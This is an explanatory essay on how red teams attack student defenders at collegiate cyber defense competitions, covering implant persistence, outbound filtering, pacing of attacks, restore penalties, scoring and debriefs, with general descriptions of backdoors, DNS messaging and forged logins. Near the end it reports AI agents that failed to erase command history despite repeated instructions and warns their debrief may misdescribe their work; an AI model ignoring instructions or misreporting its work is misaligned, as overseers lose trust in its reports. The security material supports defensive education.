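A red team with several implants on each of 100 machines also needs to know which implants still work. After the opening attack in 2013, Mudge believed he had a backdoor on every Windows machine he had broken into, but he couldn't confirm it until he set up a server to receive connections from the backdoors.

By 2018 the red team could check its access on a shared page, Levinson's Traphouse, which also served as its scoring record. Traphouse collected reports from the servers behind the genesis implants and showed in real time which student machines the team could still access. A cell that saw it was losing access could add new implants before the students removed the last one. Borges called the page "a massive help."

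Traphouse tracked only the servers that operators had connected to it, so a cell's private tools didn't appear. It also didn't show whether the students had removed a missing implant, cut its connection or just turned the machine off.

### What each defense removes

Most defensive measures defeat one layer of this arrangement and leave others in place.

| Measure | What it defeats | What can survive |
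|---|---|---|
| Killing a suspicious program | The loud working tool | The quiet implant, which can open another session |
| Changing passwords | Default and stolen logins | Implants, including any that record the new password |
| Blocking red team addresses | Scanners and servers at those addresses | Anything that uses a different address |
| Allowing only necessary outbound connections | Direct connections to the red team | Messages in permitted web or DNS traffic |
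| Requiring a login for web access | Web messages from implants without a login | DNS messages |
| Monitoring DNS | Implants that send messages through DNS | Instructions on popular websites |
| Restoring a clean snapshot | Everything installed on that machine | The original weakness, and access through other machines |

Mudge's main advice to the 2015 finalists was to restrict outbound traffic. Students usually concentrate on inbound traffic, but by the time they have a firewall, the implants are already inside and need to call out. He recommended working out which machines need to open outside connections, and for what, and blocking everything else. Students can block too much, because the scoring program must still reach the services and the pretend customers must be able to work.

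Web traffic is harder to block, since people in the company need it. Mudge suggested sending all of it through a proxy, a server that fetches pages on behalf of other machines, and requiring a username and password. Many of the red team's implants run under the machine's own system account instead of a person's, so they have no login and can't connect to the outside. Something similar happened by accident at the 2013 final, where Windows machines needed proxy settings to reach the internet. Some students never entered them, so Mudge's implants on those machines couldn't reach his outside servers.

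DNS usually remains open. A machine with no internet access can still send a lookup to the company's DNS server, which forwards it to the server responsible for that name. If the red team controls that server, the lookup and the reply can carry short messages. Mudge advised students to log every lookup and sort the log by name, because in a small competition network the red team's names should appear at the top. Students with more time could have the proxy do lookups for web browsing and block other machines from outside DNS.

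These measures keep an implant from being useful, but they don't remove it. To remove it, students have to find out how the intruder returns before they evict anyone. At Pacific Rim in 2016, Borges lost count of how often he took over a machine, fought the students for it, watched them restore it to its original vulnerable state and broke in again. He thought they were wasting their ability to restore a machine whenever they liked, because they could have closed the hole during the restore if they had first worked out how he got in. Cowen called this habit "reacting and not responding." Teams lose points while a service is down for analysis, but Borges believed they lost far more from repeated break-ins.

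Finding the cause also shows how far the damage extends. *Red Team Advice*, from the Northeast league (NECCDL), tells students who find an implant to assume that it has recorded the computer's password. It also warns that a new firewall rule may leave an operator's existing session open, and that operators whose usual machine is blocked will come in through another.

### The same layers in 2026

Eight years after the genesis bundles, outbound filtering was still the defense that red teams complained about most. *How to Win CCDC* (2026), a slide deck written from the red team's perspective, puts it first among the things that "actually stop" attackers. According to the deck, filtering cuts off implants and also alerts students to the red team's activity, presumably because each refused connection shows them which machine to examine. Not every student had learned this. NECCDL's *Regionals Debrief*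 (2026) lists remarks overheard at that year's Northeast regional, including a student's plan to "outsmart the red team," followed by a firewall rule that apparently let all traffic through.

The tools had changed less than might be expected. The Northeast league's reading list for students includes Sliver, a public command-and-control program, and Tactical RMM, which IT departments use to manage computers remotely and which is much like the program Borges had borrowed in 2016. The newest addition was AI. The Northeast red team spent more than $3,000 on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and named it most valuable player. At the national final, Qweary used AI agents to keep a list of one cell's persistence, a smaller version of Traphouse's job. The list ended with 44 entries on 13 machines, more than three per machine.

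The student team facing that cell was unusually good at finding intruders. The red team had planted the same malware on every student network to activate later, and this team was the first to find and remove it. When the red team activated it, nearly every service on the other networks failed. Using the same implant everywhere treats the teams equally, but a team that finds it can protect its whole network from the red team's biggest common attack. On the second day, this team's firewalls also kept several experienced operators out for long stretches.

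Even so, the cell never lost all its access. It had forged a login that gave it an administrator's powers across the Windows network and didn't depend on an implant on any particular machine. The students' activity forced qweary to forge it again twice on the first day. Qweary then saved it for the second day, when it still worked because the students hadn't completed the special reset that would have canceled it permanently. The students also never found the cell's persistence on eight Linux machines.

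## Opening and pacing the attack

Qweary could have kept using the forged login on the first day of the 2026 final, but saved it for the second. Red teams make choices like this all weekend. They move fast in the first few minutes. At several national finals, they then kept noticeable activity to a minimum until the students had something to lose.

### The first few minutes

Mudge walked into the red team's room at the 2013 final about 45 minutes before the start. He had his backdoors ready and was about to set up the server that would control them when Cowen shouted "go! go! go!" at 10 a.m. At nationals, the students may first touch their machines at the same moment the red team starts.

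He began by scanning for the easiest ways in. Some Windows machines had a well-known old flaw, and the others accepted default passwords. He then tried default passwords on the Unix machines, while scripts installed a backdoor on each machine he entered. By his account on the Cobalt Strike blog, the sweep took one to two minutes and covered the Windows and Unix machines on every team's network, except for a few that ran Solaris, a less common kind of Unix.

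He had help from a list of likely default passwords, which the red team received because its worm, a self-spreading program written by Mubix, had been banned. No red team had been given such a list at a national final before. At the Northeast regional, according to Hurricane Labs, the red team gets the same packet of starting passwords as the students.

Mudge ran the 2013 attack manually because his earlier scripts had relied on assumptions about the network that he then had to correct. In 2015 the red team went back to using a script, which it started on the captain's word. Mudge told that year's finalists on the Cobalt Strike blog that their networks would stay uncompromised for about five seconds. By 2018, operators had automated the scanning, the break-ins and the installation of the shared implants. Borges wrote on Nexus Decode that they controlled machines on every network "in well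 under the five minute mark."

The 2026 accounts describe a longer opening, though they measure different things. Qweary's cell took control of its opponents' whole Windows network within 15 minutes, which gives an attacker more than a foothold on each machine would. The Star reported that Borges was still trying that morning to get malicious software onto several dozen machines, with AI agents doing the repetitive work.

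Eight students starting on an unfamiliar network can't change every password in two minutes, or even five. Mudge told the finalists, "There's nothing you can do about it."

### The same start for everybody

Mudge checked for equal access before doing anything else, because an opening attack that worked on nine networks and failed on the tenth would give one team a large advantage for no good reason.

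In 2013, once the server for the backdoors was running, one red team member could see that he had access to every Windows machine in the competition. He then helped his colleagues connect to the backdoors on the networks they were attacking.

The check covers only one moment, and the teams' situations diverge afterwards. Finalists defended two networks that year, one representing the company's office and one in the cloud. By the second morning, the red team still had access to Windows machines in every team's cloud network, but it had access to office machines on only most teams, and presumably none on the rest. Most of that difference came from the students' own work, which a competition ought to reward.

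CCDC's red teams standardize the opening and then leave the cells to their own judgment, but some exercises keep the attack equal for longer. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes one with 40 participants, in which the professionals on the red team followed a predefined scenario so that every blue team faced an equal load. A fixed scenario is fairer, but attackers who follow it can't exploit a mistake that a particular team has just made, so students get less experience against an opponent who reacts to them.

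### From prevention to response

The best argument for letting the red team in at the start, which seems a strange way to test defenders, comes from an event that worked differently.

At the 2019 CyberForce competition, the organizers planted 22 weaknesses in each team's machines, and the red team had to break in through them. Three of the 22 never worked. Phan found that on average only about four were usable against any given team, which helps explain why a fifth of the teams kept every attacker out. Adding more attackers, or better ones, didn't help, because even a skilled attacker needed a usable weakness to get in. Phan concluded that the winners had shown they could find and close planted holes, but the event hadn't tested whether they could read logs, notice an intruder or respond to one.

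He proposed an "assume breach" model, in which the attacker starts inside, the defenders lose no points for the initial entry, and scoring focuses on how they respond. CCDC's opening is close to this, except that the red team still has to break in, which it does before anyone can stop it. Mudge described the result as "an intrusion detection and response game," and he wanted students to assume that an attacker was already there.

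The entry still costs points in CCDC, but if every team loses the same number in the first two minutes, the ranking doesn't change.

Some organizers have gone further to keep the attackers inside the students' networks. At the 2019 Northeast regional, the red team was allowed to use a machine behind each student team's firewall and could change that machine's address. A volunteer explained on the Hurricane Labs blog that this forced students to do more than guard the network's border.

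Not every region lets the red team attack immediately. In *CCDC and CTFs*, scriptjunkie, a CCDC red team member, wrote that students at many events get time to start defending before the attack begins. A reader commenting as Jordan complained that some regions kept the red team out for the whole first day, others for an hour, and others not at all. An hour is long enough to change the passwords and close the obvious holes, so prevention matters much more at events with that much delay. A team that wins its regional through a fast first hour may find that skill less useful at nationals.

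### A quiet day and a loud one

After breaking into everything, the 2013 national red team went quiet, under strict instructions to do nothing on the first day that might reveal its presence. Mudge spent the day recording keystrokes, copying interesting files, taking screenshots and occasionally looking for machines the opening attack had missed.

He told the 2015 finalists that the red team did this so students would think they were facing "the worst red team ever." Students would then get on with their injects, save snapshots of their work and come to trust the network they had built, and so would have something to lose.

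On the second morning of the 2013 event, Cowen put on loud classical music and told the red team to destroy every machine it controlled. Mudge, who preferred to keep his access until the end of an event, found the order "scary" because he might not regain access to the machines he destroyed. The cycle of destroying and restoring machines continued all morning.

The broad plan seems to have lasted. Flahive (2017), in *Competition Tests Mettle Of Top Student Cyber Defenders*, described the second day of that year's final as "designed to confuse, disorient and fluster students." Regional red teams do something similar. In *Conquering Goliath as a CCDC Blue Teamer*, ap3x, who competed before joining red teams in three regions, warns students that the red team will explore, spread, install ways back in and wait for the right moment before it starts destroying things.

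A quiet first day is a good test of whether students look for intruders when nothing seems wrong. It also gives less experienced teams several hours to get their services running, which they might never manage under constant attack. The drawback is that a team may believe all day that it is doing well and learn otherwise only when its servers start to fail.

The schedule needs two days. In 2020 the pandemic forced the Northeast regional online and cut it from 16 hours over two days to six hours on Saturday. In Hurricane Labs' *NECCDC 2020* (2020), a volunteer reports that the red team kept some access to every competing team throughout, and attributes this to the shorter event. Working remotely had also made it easier to prepare the tools. The US National Security Agency's exercise for military academies is at the other extreme, and ran for four days in 2016. The students worked from about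 nine in the morning until ten at night, and the attacks continued while they slept.

### The snapshot dilemma

Mudge called the students' position on the second morning a catch-22, because their own snapshots contained the red team's implants and the original image contained none of their work.

Students couldn't avoid this by saving a snapshot earlier. If a network is clean for only five seconds, almost every snapshot they take will be of a machine the red team has already entered. The only copy from before the attack is the organizers', and it has the same holes the red team used to get in the first time.

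Many teams at the 2013 final kept restoring their own snapshots all morning and gave up on them by midday. When teams restored the original image instead, the red team broke back into their cloud networks and reinstalled its backdoors, which Mudge described as "pretty easy." The office networks were harder to reach by then, but the original Windows image contained the backdoor the organizers had planted, so some teams that restored it gave the red team a route to their internal machines.

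This is slightly at odds with Mudge's advice to the 2015 finalists that restoring the original was worth the risk, but both may be right. A red team that is wrecking ten networks at once probably won't notice immediately that one server has gone back to its default password. That gives the students a few minutes to change it, though they need to be quick if the machine is reachable from outside.

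By 2018, Borges had concluded that CCDC was "no longer a hardening and revert competition" because the red team's implants were getting into the backups. In his view, students now had to hunt for the intruder, take apart the intruder's tools and work out how the intruder first got in. This is the red team's view, but it agrees with what happened to the 2013 teams.

Organizers have since raised the penalty for restoring servers too. Under the Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026), a team loses 30 points for returning a server to its pre-competition state. The penalty for each request that carries one is multiplied by the next number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which every number is the sum of the two before it.

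| Request | Multiplier | Cost | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 3rd | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 4th | 3 | 90 | 210 |
| 5th | 5 | 150 | 360 |
| 6th | 8 | 240 | 600 |
| 7th | 13 | 390 | 990 |

Each team has a budget of 1,000 points for such help. A team that requests only clean servers can have seven, because an eighth would take 630 points, more than it has left. No team could get through a morning like the one in 2013 by requesting a clean server each time. The first two servers take few enough points to request as soon as something goes badly wrong. After that, a team does better to find out how the intruder is returning before it requests another.

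### Holding back in 2026

Qweary's description of the 2026 final doesn't mention an order to stay silent, but Qweary still saved the forged login for later. Qweary could do this because the cell had other ways in.

Holding access in reserve worked this time, but it is risky. Waiting avoids giving the students activity to notice, but it also gives them a night and a morning to close the access by accident, for instance with a routine password change.

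The whole red team took the same gamble with the malware it had planted on every student network. The gamble failed only against the team facing Qweary's cell, which found the malware sooner than other teams did. For everyone else, the board showing which services were working turned almost entirely red.

Finding it first was probably the best detection at the event, but it helped the team less than one might expect because the cell was already keeping six or seven of the team's services down by other means. The team ended with fewer than 1,000 points for scored services. One operator had filled a server's disk and kept it full for most of the second day. Egyp7, frustrated by the firewalls, knocked out the team's DNS, and the students needed about an hour to restore it. Qweary later took it down again, then took down the replacement the students had built. They recovered both times.

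Setting off the malware everywhere at once gave every team the same time to find it. The cells' other actions were much less even across teams, since only one student team had to deal with Egyp7.

### Turning the pressure up or down

Within this plan, a red team lead can make things harder or easier for individual teams. When the lead at the 2026 Western Regional did this, AI agents helped Qweary respond almost immediately. The agents also scripted and scheduled attacks for the stages in which the red team escalated, the last of which the red team called "release the Kraken."

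In 2018 the national red team's shared status page, Traphouse, had charts to guide such decisions. They let operators see "which teams are doing well and which blue teams could use some extra attention," as Borges put it. He may have meant teams that had shut the red team out or teams that were ahead, which are different reasons to attack, though they will often apply to the same team. The students have less information. Under the 2026 rules on the NCCDC site, they see no running totals during play, although the organizers may give out rankings at the start of each day.

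Adjusting the attack to each team makes sense for teaching, because a team that has locked everything down by noon needs a harder problem and a team with nothing working needs time to rebuild. But the same adjustments also change the scores. When Borges wrote about evening the playing field at the 2016 Western Regional, he was describing a chance to take every team down. In some cases, he wrote in *Red Teaming at WRCCDC 2016*, the red team did so in ways that made teams fail the service checks but left its own access intact.

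Taking every team down for the same length of time lowers the scores of the better teams more. Suppose there are 100 service checks, and that without the red team's intervention one team would pass 90 and another 60. If the red team takes both down for 40 checks, and they pass the remaining 60 at their usual rates, the first team passes 54 and the second 36. The stronger team's lead shrinks from 30 checks to 18. If the red team instead targets the stronger team more heavily, keeping it down for 60 checks and the weaker one for 40, both teams pass 36.

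Unlike red teams that try to even things out, the one at the 2023 Northeast regional aimed to "differentiate teams," a volunteer there wrote in Hurricane Labs' *NECCDC 2023* (2023). It took over every team's account with Amazon, whose cloud hosted all of the students' machines. It announced itself by defacing the teams' websites, then shut machines down. By the end, about half of the teams had removed all the access the red team knew of. The top three teams had all regained control of their accounts by the second morning.

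All the teams had the same problem, and those that solved it early came out on top, as one would hope if the contest rewards a good response. This is only one event and three teams, and recovering early also leaves more time for injects. Still, it supports an equal attack followed by a race to recover more than it supports leveling the scores afterwards. Anyone using the results to measure skill has a further reason to be wary of uneven pressure.

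### Is it good for the students?

The people who run the national red team think the stress is part of the lesson. Anderson, its co-founder, wrote in Security Intelligence that the competition lets students feel the "chaos and stress" of a company that has been breached but still has customers to serve. He thought coping with failures was one of the main things that separated good teams from the others. Cowen told Flahive that breaking into a computer is really easy, and that the point is to teach students how to defend a real network. Mudge thought anyone who had won a regional could handle a great challenge.

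Military educators have made a similar case with somewhat more evidence. *The Use of Cyber-Defense Exercises in Undergraduate Computing Education* (Petullo, Moses and colleagues, 2016) describes how West Point prepares for the NSA exercise. Its instructors reviewed the previous year's break-ins and challenged a small group of students to make those particular weaknesses impossible. Two students and a faculty adviser then wrote an extension to Linux that marks any message carrying confidential data, so that a filter can stop it from leaving the network. The students clearly learned from the defeat, but they had most of a year to think about it, while a CCDC team has only the time before its next server fails.

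The critics include people with as much experience, such as Chris Eagle of the Naval Postgraduate School, whose team has twice won the hacking contest at DEF CON. scriptjunkie quotes him as saying that the only real lesson of the NSA exercise was to "know when to walk away." Eagle objected to decade-old servers and backdoors installed in advance, which he thought turned the exercise into forensics. scriptjunkie replied that CCDC's red teams have no access before the start, and that finding an intruder who is already inside is a useful skill anyway. The second reply is stronger, because when an attack takes two minutes and nobody can prevent it, it makes little difference to students whether it came just before the start or just after.

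Instructors at the Air Force Academy had other complaints about the NSA exercise. They argued that contests built around separate hacking puzzles give clearer feedback, balance attack and defense better, motivate students more and take less time. The academy stayed out of the 2016 exercise partly for these reasons. Petullo and colleagues accepted many of these points but said such contests couldn't recreate an intelligent, determined adversary on their own.

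Green told Kennesaw State University (2017) that the CCDC event isn't about "burning boxes," which is almost exactly what Cowen had ordered four years earlier. The captain of the Brigham Young University team, which came third in the 2017 final, compared the competition to a Thanksgiving plate with too much of everything on it. "And now you gotta eat it all. And you just can't," he told Flahive.

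Research on cyber exercises gives the critics some support when it comes to beginners. Glas, Messmann and Pernul (2024), in *Complex yet attainable*, review earlier studies in which trainees felt bombarded with information, didn't know where to start, became frustrated and sometimes gave up. They then designed an exercise with more guidance and tried it on 89 novices at ten events. The participants found it motivating, and tests before and after showed that they had learned from it. The result supports guidance for beginners but is much weaker evidence about finalists, who have already won a regional and have often practiced for years.

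*AEGIS* (2026), a paper on generating attacks for large defense exercises, takes a position that fits both groups, based on two ideas from psychology. People become absorbed in a task when its difficulty matches their skill, and they remember more when learning takes effort. Both ideas imply that an attack can be too easy as well as too hard, and that the right level depends on who is defending.

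CCDC roughly matches the attack to the defenders' skill from one stage of the season to the next. According to ap3x, the red team mostly tests its tools and runs light attacks at the qualifiers, and saves its best tricks for regionals and nationals. The Northeast league also caps the red team's deductions at half of the points available to a team. Matching is harder within a single event, because the same opening attack has to suit both the eventual winner and the team that comes last.

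Some participants do seem to value the pressure. Two employees of the software company Dynatrace (2026) wrote about playing in an event linked to Locked Shields, a NATO-affiliated defense exercise, in which 16 teams faced about 6,000 attacks. They remembered the pace more than the scale, and felt that they had learned a great deal in a short time. However, they were working professionals who had come back year after year, which people who hated the event would be unlikely to do.

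Humor helps as well. At the 2026 Western Regional, the random sirens and lights brought one person close to flipping a table several times. But the red team worked on a stage in full view, and Qweary recalls students looking up at whoever had just broken their service and both sides bursting out laughing. One team got its machines back from ransomware in exchange for five squats per red team member. It is hard for students to feel helpless when they can bargain like this, and the deal let the team get back to work.

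The four-hour cycle of destruction is harder to justify than the opening. The first time a restored server fails, students learn that their snapshot isn't safe. The second time, they may realize that something inside it is making outbound connections. By the fifth, a team that hasn't worked this out is mostly practicing the restore procedure. Working it out depends partly on luck, such as whether someone is looking at the right screen when an implant connects. A red team that cared only about teaching would probably ease off after two or three rounds or leave a more obvious trail. That would be awkward in a contest, because a hint is unfair unless every team gets it.

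At the shortened 2020 Northeast regional, no team completely removed the red team at any point in the six hours. Each team got to question the attackers afterwards, and the volunteer who wrote about the event for Hurricane Labs thought this was one of the most valuable things the students took away.

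## Scoring, recording and explaining the attacks

Students who question their attackers on the last day get better answers if the attackers kept notes. Attackers at the national final have a reason to keep notes, because the organizers want evidence before they deduct points from a blue team for a break-in.

### From a break-in to a score

An operator who gets into a machine files a report of what they reached and how. The organizers accept or reject it, and if they accept it, the blue team loses points.

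The students can then file a report of their own. Under NCCDC's 2026 rules, the report has to describe what happened, including the network addresses involved, a timeline, any passwords the attackers cracked and the damage they did. It also has to discuss what the attack affected and give a plan for fixing it. A thorough report that correctly identifies a successful attack "may reduce" the penalty for it, but a vague or incomplete one will not.

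The national rules don't specify how many points a team loses for an intrusion. The 2026 Northeast regional capped the red team's deductions at half of the points a team could have earned, which can be most of what it did earn. Suppose 10,000 points are available and a team earns 6,000. The red team can take up to 5,000 of them, leaving 1,000. If the students win back half of that loss through incident reports, they finish with 3,500. A team that reports well could therefore beat a rival that defended somewhat better but filed no incident reports.

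In the Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League, organizers check at random whether a pretend employee can still connect to a system, and the team loses 5 points from its 1,000-point support budget for each failure. If students disable an account because the red team stole its password, and two checks then find that employee locked out, the team loses 10 points. It can recover them if it files an incident report explaining the root cause, the red team confirms the activity, and disabling the account was an appropriate response. If the red team never used the account, the team can't recover the points. A very poor report can add to the red team's deductions.

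So the students sometimes need the attackers' account of what happened. They also need to be sure there was an attack. NECCDL warns them against reporting "bogus incidents," and its example of a really bad one is mistaking the organizers' service checker for an intruder. It also asks students to write the executive summary in words their grandparents would understand.

Some events give points for reports instead of only refunding penalties. The National CyberWatch Center's *2025 Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition Qualifier Team Packet* (2025) assigns 10 to 20 percent of the score to exploitation and incident response combined. Judges grade each report on clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, and can give negative marks for frivolous ones.

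At Iowa State University's competition, which isn't part of CCDC, the red team grades the defenders. According to ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide*, that grade is worth 10 percent of the total score and covers, among other things, whether the students took appropriate measures. The students' intrusion reports, which they can submit every two hours, are worth another 5 percent. At the competition Illinois State University describes, the red team's assessment of the defenses is worth 20 percent. Unlike a list of penalties, a grade can give students credit for handling a break-in well, but it relies more on the attackers' judgment, and two operators may judge the same defense differently.

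### What the points encourage

Red team operators choose their targets partly by how many points they are worth. At the 2010 Mid-Atlantic regional, the red team found a flaw that let it download every record in a database. The team's captain wrote in Tenable's *The Mid-Atlantic Regional CCDC 2010 Event* (2010) that the download did not affect the score and that future events would address the problem. In 2012 the same regional had a list of point values for attacks, which the National CyberWatch Center's guide reproduces.

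| What the red team obtained (Mid-Atlantic, 2012) | Points the blue team lost |
|---|---|
| Administrator access to a machine | 100 |
| Ordinary user access to a machine | 25 |
| User names and passwords | 50 |
| A sensitive file, such as company data | 25 |
| Customers' card numbers | 50 |
| Customers' names, addresses and card numbers | 200 |
| Encrypted customer data | 25 |

Students lost 150 points when an operator took over a machine as administrator and copied its passwords, and 350 in total if the operator also took customers' names, addresses and card numbers. They lost no more points if the operator came back half an hour later by the same route, but they did if the operator used a different method on the same machine.

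The 2013 national final also counted each method once. Mudge wrote on the Cobalt Strike blog that there was "no point in exploiting systems time and again with the same thing." Card data was still valuable. Publishing customers' card numbers on the company's website was one of the biggest penalties the red team could inflict, so it did this to every team it could.

The once-per-method rule is probably good for teaching, since it gives operators a reason to show students more kinds of attack. But it didn't prevent repetition. The red team wrecked the same machines all through the second morning, and although it earned no further credit for break-ins, the students still lost points for the outages.

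Outages can affect scores more than intrusion penalties do. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* gives the final scores of five blue teams in a 2017 exercise at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. Penalties for attacks ranged from 5,000 to 12,000 points, a gap of 7,000, while the points for keeping services available differed by almost 18,000 between the best and worst teams. The defenders presumably caused some of the outages themselves, so the availability gap isn't a measure of the attackers' work. But the penalties alone would leave out whatever the attackers contributed to that gap.

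### Proof that the red team was there

Organizers have looked for ways to verify break-ins without relying on operators' reports. At the 2010 Mid-Atlantic regional, operators ran a program on each machine they compromised to update the scoring system. The national final adopted a similar method in 2018. Operators had to plant a marker, called a flag, on a machine they controlled, and the organizers' software on that machine checked their access. Borges wrote on Nexus Decode that the software also verified the red team's persistence.

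A marker is good evidence that the red team controlled a machine, but it doesn't show how the operator got in, what they took, whether the students noticed or whether the operator is still connected. At the 2026 final, according to Qweary, a scheduled task on one student machine kept two markers in place until the last second with no operator connected. This was still real persistence, which the students had failed to remove.

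Markers can also fail. ISEAGE's *Red Team Debrief* (2026), a set of slides from Iowa State's February competition, lists "missing flags" and trouble with remote connections among the red team's problems.

The largest gap in the record is access that nobody reports. An operator may copy files from a forgotten server without the students noticing, then be too busy to write it up. On the Iowa slides, an operator mentions being on one machine "for a long time unnoticed" but doesn't say how long. Operators also save access for later, as Qweary did with the forged login. So a low penalty count doesn't show that a team's network is free of intruders.

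Security staff often describe intrusions by dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Calculating it for a CCDC team requires matching the red team operator's record of the entry with the students' record of the discovery. If the students never discover the intruder, the dwell time is at least the time from the entry to the end of the event.

The red team's part of this record has improved. By 2013 the national red team had a system, built by Levinson and two colleagues, that automatically logged activity from one widely used attack program. By 2018 his Traphouse could handle scoring and reporting in the same way for several regions.

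The students' half is harder to improve, partly because the red team destroys evidence. The first thing Egyp7 taught Qweary was to erase the command history on every machine. Near the end of the 2026 final, Qweary's cell permanently deleted 1,000 customer accounts using requests that Qweary calls indistinguishable from an administrator's. Students who found the accounts missing would have had trouble proving that an attacker was responsible, and would have had to ask the red team how it happened.

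### What the red team tells students afterwards

The most specific explanation comes from the cell that attacked the team. The NCCDC rules bar students from contacting the red team during play but let them talk at official breakfasts, dinners and receptions. Students can ask why a particular server kept failing, and the operator who kept breaking it may be present. However, the answers depend on what tired people remember, and students may not know enough to ask. For example, they are unlikely to ask about an implant they never found.

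Formal debriefs are short. The 2026 Northeast schedule set aside 45 minutes on Sunday morning, just before the awards, for the red team and two groups of organizers to debrief everyone. That is enough time to go through the mistakes most teams made, but probably not to explain to each team what happened to it over the weekend.

Cowen's annual red team debrief at the national final is also for everyone. Borges wrote on Nexus Decode that the 2018 debrief covered the red team's general methods, listed many of its custom tools and gave advice on responding to incidents. He thought teams that went to nationals without studying these debriefs were at a disadvantage. Students can learn a good deal about next year's opponent from the debriefs, but little about what happened on their own network.

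The Iowa slides are more casual but have the same strengths and limits. According to the slides, default passwords were the most common way in, and about a quarter of the teams had left a web application's secret key at an easily guessed default, which let the attacker become an administrator. A student can check for both mistakes in minutes once somebody has pointed them out.

In 2026, Qweary's AI agents came closer to producing a full account of one network. They kept a running log of both days, then wrote a 703-line debrief. It mapped the network, analyzed the passwords the cell had stolen, assessed the blue team's play, and listed every technique the cell had used, with a defense against each. It also explained what the attacks on the simulated water plant would have meant for safety at a real one.

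Such a document could give students information that a conversation would leave out, because it covers implants their team never found. Two operators working from memory would struggle to give as full an account of the weekend. But someone should check the document against other records before students rely on it. During the same event, Qweary caught the agents failing to erase their command history despite repeated instructions, and an agent that skips a step may also describe its work wrongly. Qweary says the students and organizers use the debrief "to learn from the engagement," but doesn't describe anyone doing so.

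Under the 2025 Mid-Atlantic qualifier's rules, judges don't share incident report scores with the teams, although faculty advisers may receive a debriefing. A student could write a careful report and never find out whether it was right. The National CyberWatch Center's packet also forbids participants to publish details of the competition or assessments of how any team performed. The ban may keep the contest fair for teams that compete later, but it makes it harder for students elsewhere to learn from what happened.

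The National CyberWatch Center's older guide recommends that teams hold their own review soon after the event to discuss which skills they lacked, what went wrong with communication and which strategies failed. Although the guide spends several pages on how to improve a team's score, it also says that "A team's final score in the CCDC doesn't matter." The review can uncover problems within the team that no attacker could have seen, but it can't reveal an intrusion that nobody on the team noticed.

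### Do students learn from it?

There is very little evidence on whether these explanations work. The most direct test is a small study of the 2017 exercise at Masaryk University. Only 20 of the 40 participants were learners. They were professionals from security response teams in Central Europe, split into five blue teams of four, and all five teams faced the same scripted attack.

The exercise lasted six hours. After a break, each team spent ten minutes with an interactive graph of its own score, which began at 100,000 points and mostly fell. Each attack or business task that changed the score appeared as a dot, which the learners could open to see the reason. They could also record whether they had recognized the attack at the time. The researchers logged the learners' clicks and then gave them a short questionnaire.

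The logs were usable for 18 of the 20 learners, who typically spent three to five minutes on the graph. Thirteen learners rated whether the graph gave useful feedback, and their average was 3.53 out of 5. One team didn't answer. The highest-scoring team gave the graph its lowest rating, 2.5, perhaps because the team already knew what it had done wrong.

The comments are more informative than the average. Three teams wanted more detail, including how an attack had happened as well as what it was. In another comment, a team complained that some attacks had taken place well before they appeared on the graph. They appeared late because the red team had entered its penalties late and by hand. CCDC's records may well lag in the same way when operators write their reports between break-ins.

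Tired professionals were willing to look at the feedback and found it fairly useful. The study doesn't establish whether they learned anything from it, because the researchers didn't test anyone's knowledge before and after and had no comparison team without the graph. They described research on feedback in this kind of exercise as "very scarce" and believed theirs was the first attempt to study it.

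Glas and colleagues found that their novices had learned, but their finding concerns a guided exercise as a whole, not a debrief. West Point's Linux extension grew out of a review of old break-ins. That is a more impressive result than a good rating, but it is a single case.

The evidence that CCDC's own debriefs are useful comes mainly from people who give them or take part in them. Borges thinks the debriefs help teams win, which is plausible because they describe the tools those teams are about to face. But teams that study old debriefs carefully probably prepare carefully in other ways too, so their results would be weak evidence that the debriefs help.

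Old mistakes can persist even if debriefs work, because new students keep replacing those who learned from them. Default passwords let Mudge into student machines in 2013, and they were still the most common way in at Iowa State in 2026. Anderson wrote in Security Intelligence that many of the core lessons had stayed the same over almost 20 years, despite huge changes in technology. CCDC limits each student to five seasons, so every red team keeps meeting people who are hearing the advice for the first time.

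A fairer test would follow the same students. Organizers could give half the teams at a practice event a detailed account of how the red team got in and stayed in, and the other half only their scores. A few weeks later, a red team could attack all of them again with the same methods on a different network and record how long each team took to find the red team. The teams that saw only their scores could get the full account afterwards.

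## How closely the volunteers resemble real intruders

A test like that would measure how quickly students find the red team. It would be a weaker guide to how quickly they would find a criminal or a spy, because few real intruders work under the same conditions as the volunteers.

The best recent figures on real intruders come from two yearly reports. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, draws on more than 500,000 hours of the company's investigations in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Neither includes undiscovered intrusions, so both probably make intruders look a little easier to catch than they are. In the table, the figures for entry and dwell time are Mandiant's and those for motives are Verizon's.

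| | CCDC volunteers | Real intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Default passwords and old flaws, within minutes | Exploited flaws 32%, voice phishing 11%, another intruder's access 10%, email phishing 6% |
| Knowledge of the network | Sometimes a list of likely passwords; about ten identical networks | From almost none to stolen passwords and access bought from other criminals |
| Time available | Usually two days | Median of 14 days before discovery, 122 for espionage |
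| Goal | To test and teach students, under a points system | Money in 88% of complex intrusions, espionage in 12% |
| Noise | At several finals, quiet on day one and destructive on day two | Spies stay quiet; ransomware groups eventually announce themselves |
| Tools | Custom implants, commercial attack software, remote-management programs | Much the same, with remote-management programs growing fast |
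| Reaction to defenders | Operators change tools and routes, but can't pick an easier target | Intruders change tools, erase logs or go elsewhere |
| Number of targets | One blue team per cell, about ten in all | One organization, or many at once |
| Cost of being caught | A foothold, which colleagues can often replace | Access, tools and accounts, and possibly prosecution |

### Getting in

Default passwords appear in real networks as well as in competitions. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described two red team tests it had run at the same time, one at a government services organization and one at a water utility. The attack on the government services organization began with a web application that still had its default login (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*).

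Old flaws are common in real attacks too. Verizon examined 991 vulnerabilities from CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. Attackers tried to exploit nearly half of them almost every day of the year, and only a fifth of those dated from 2024 or 2025.

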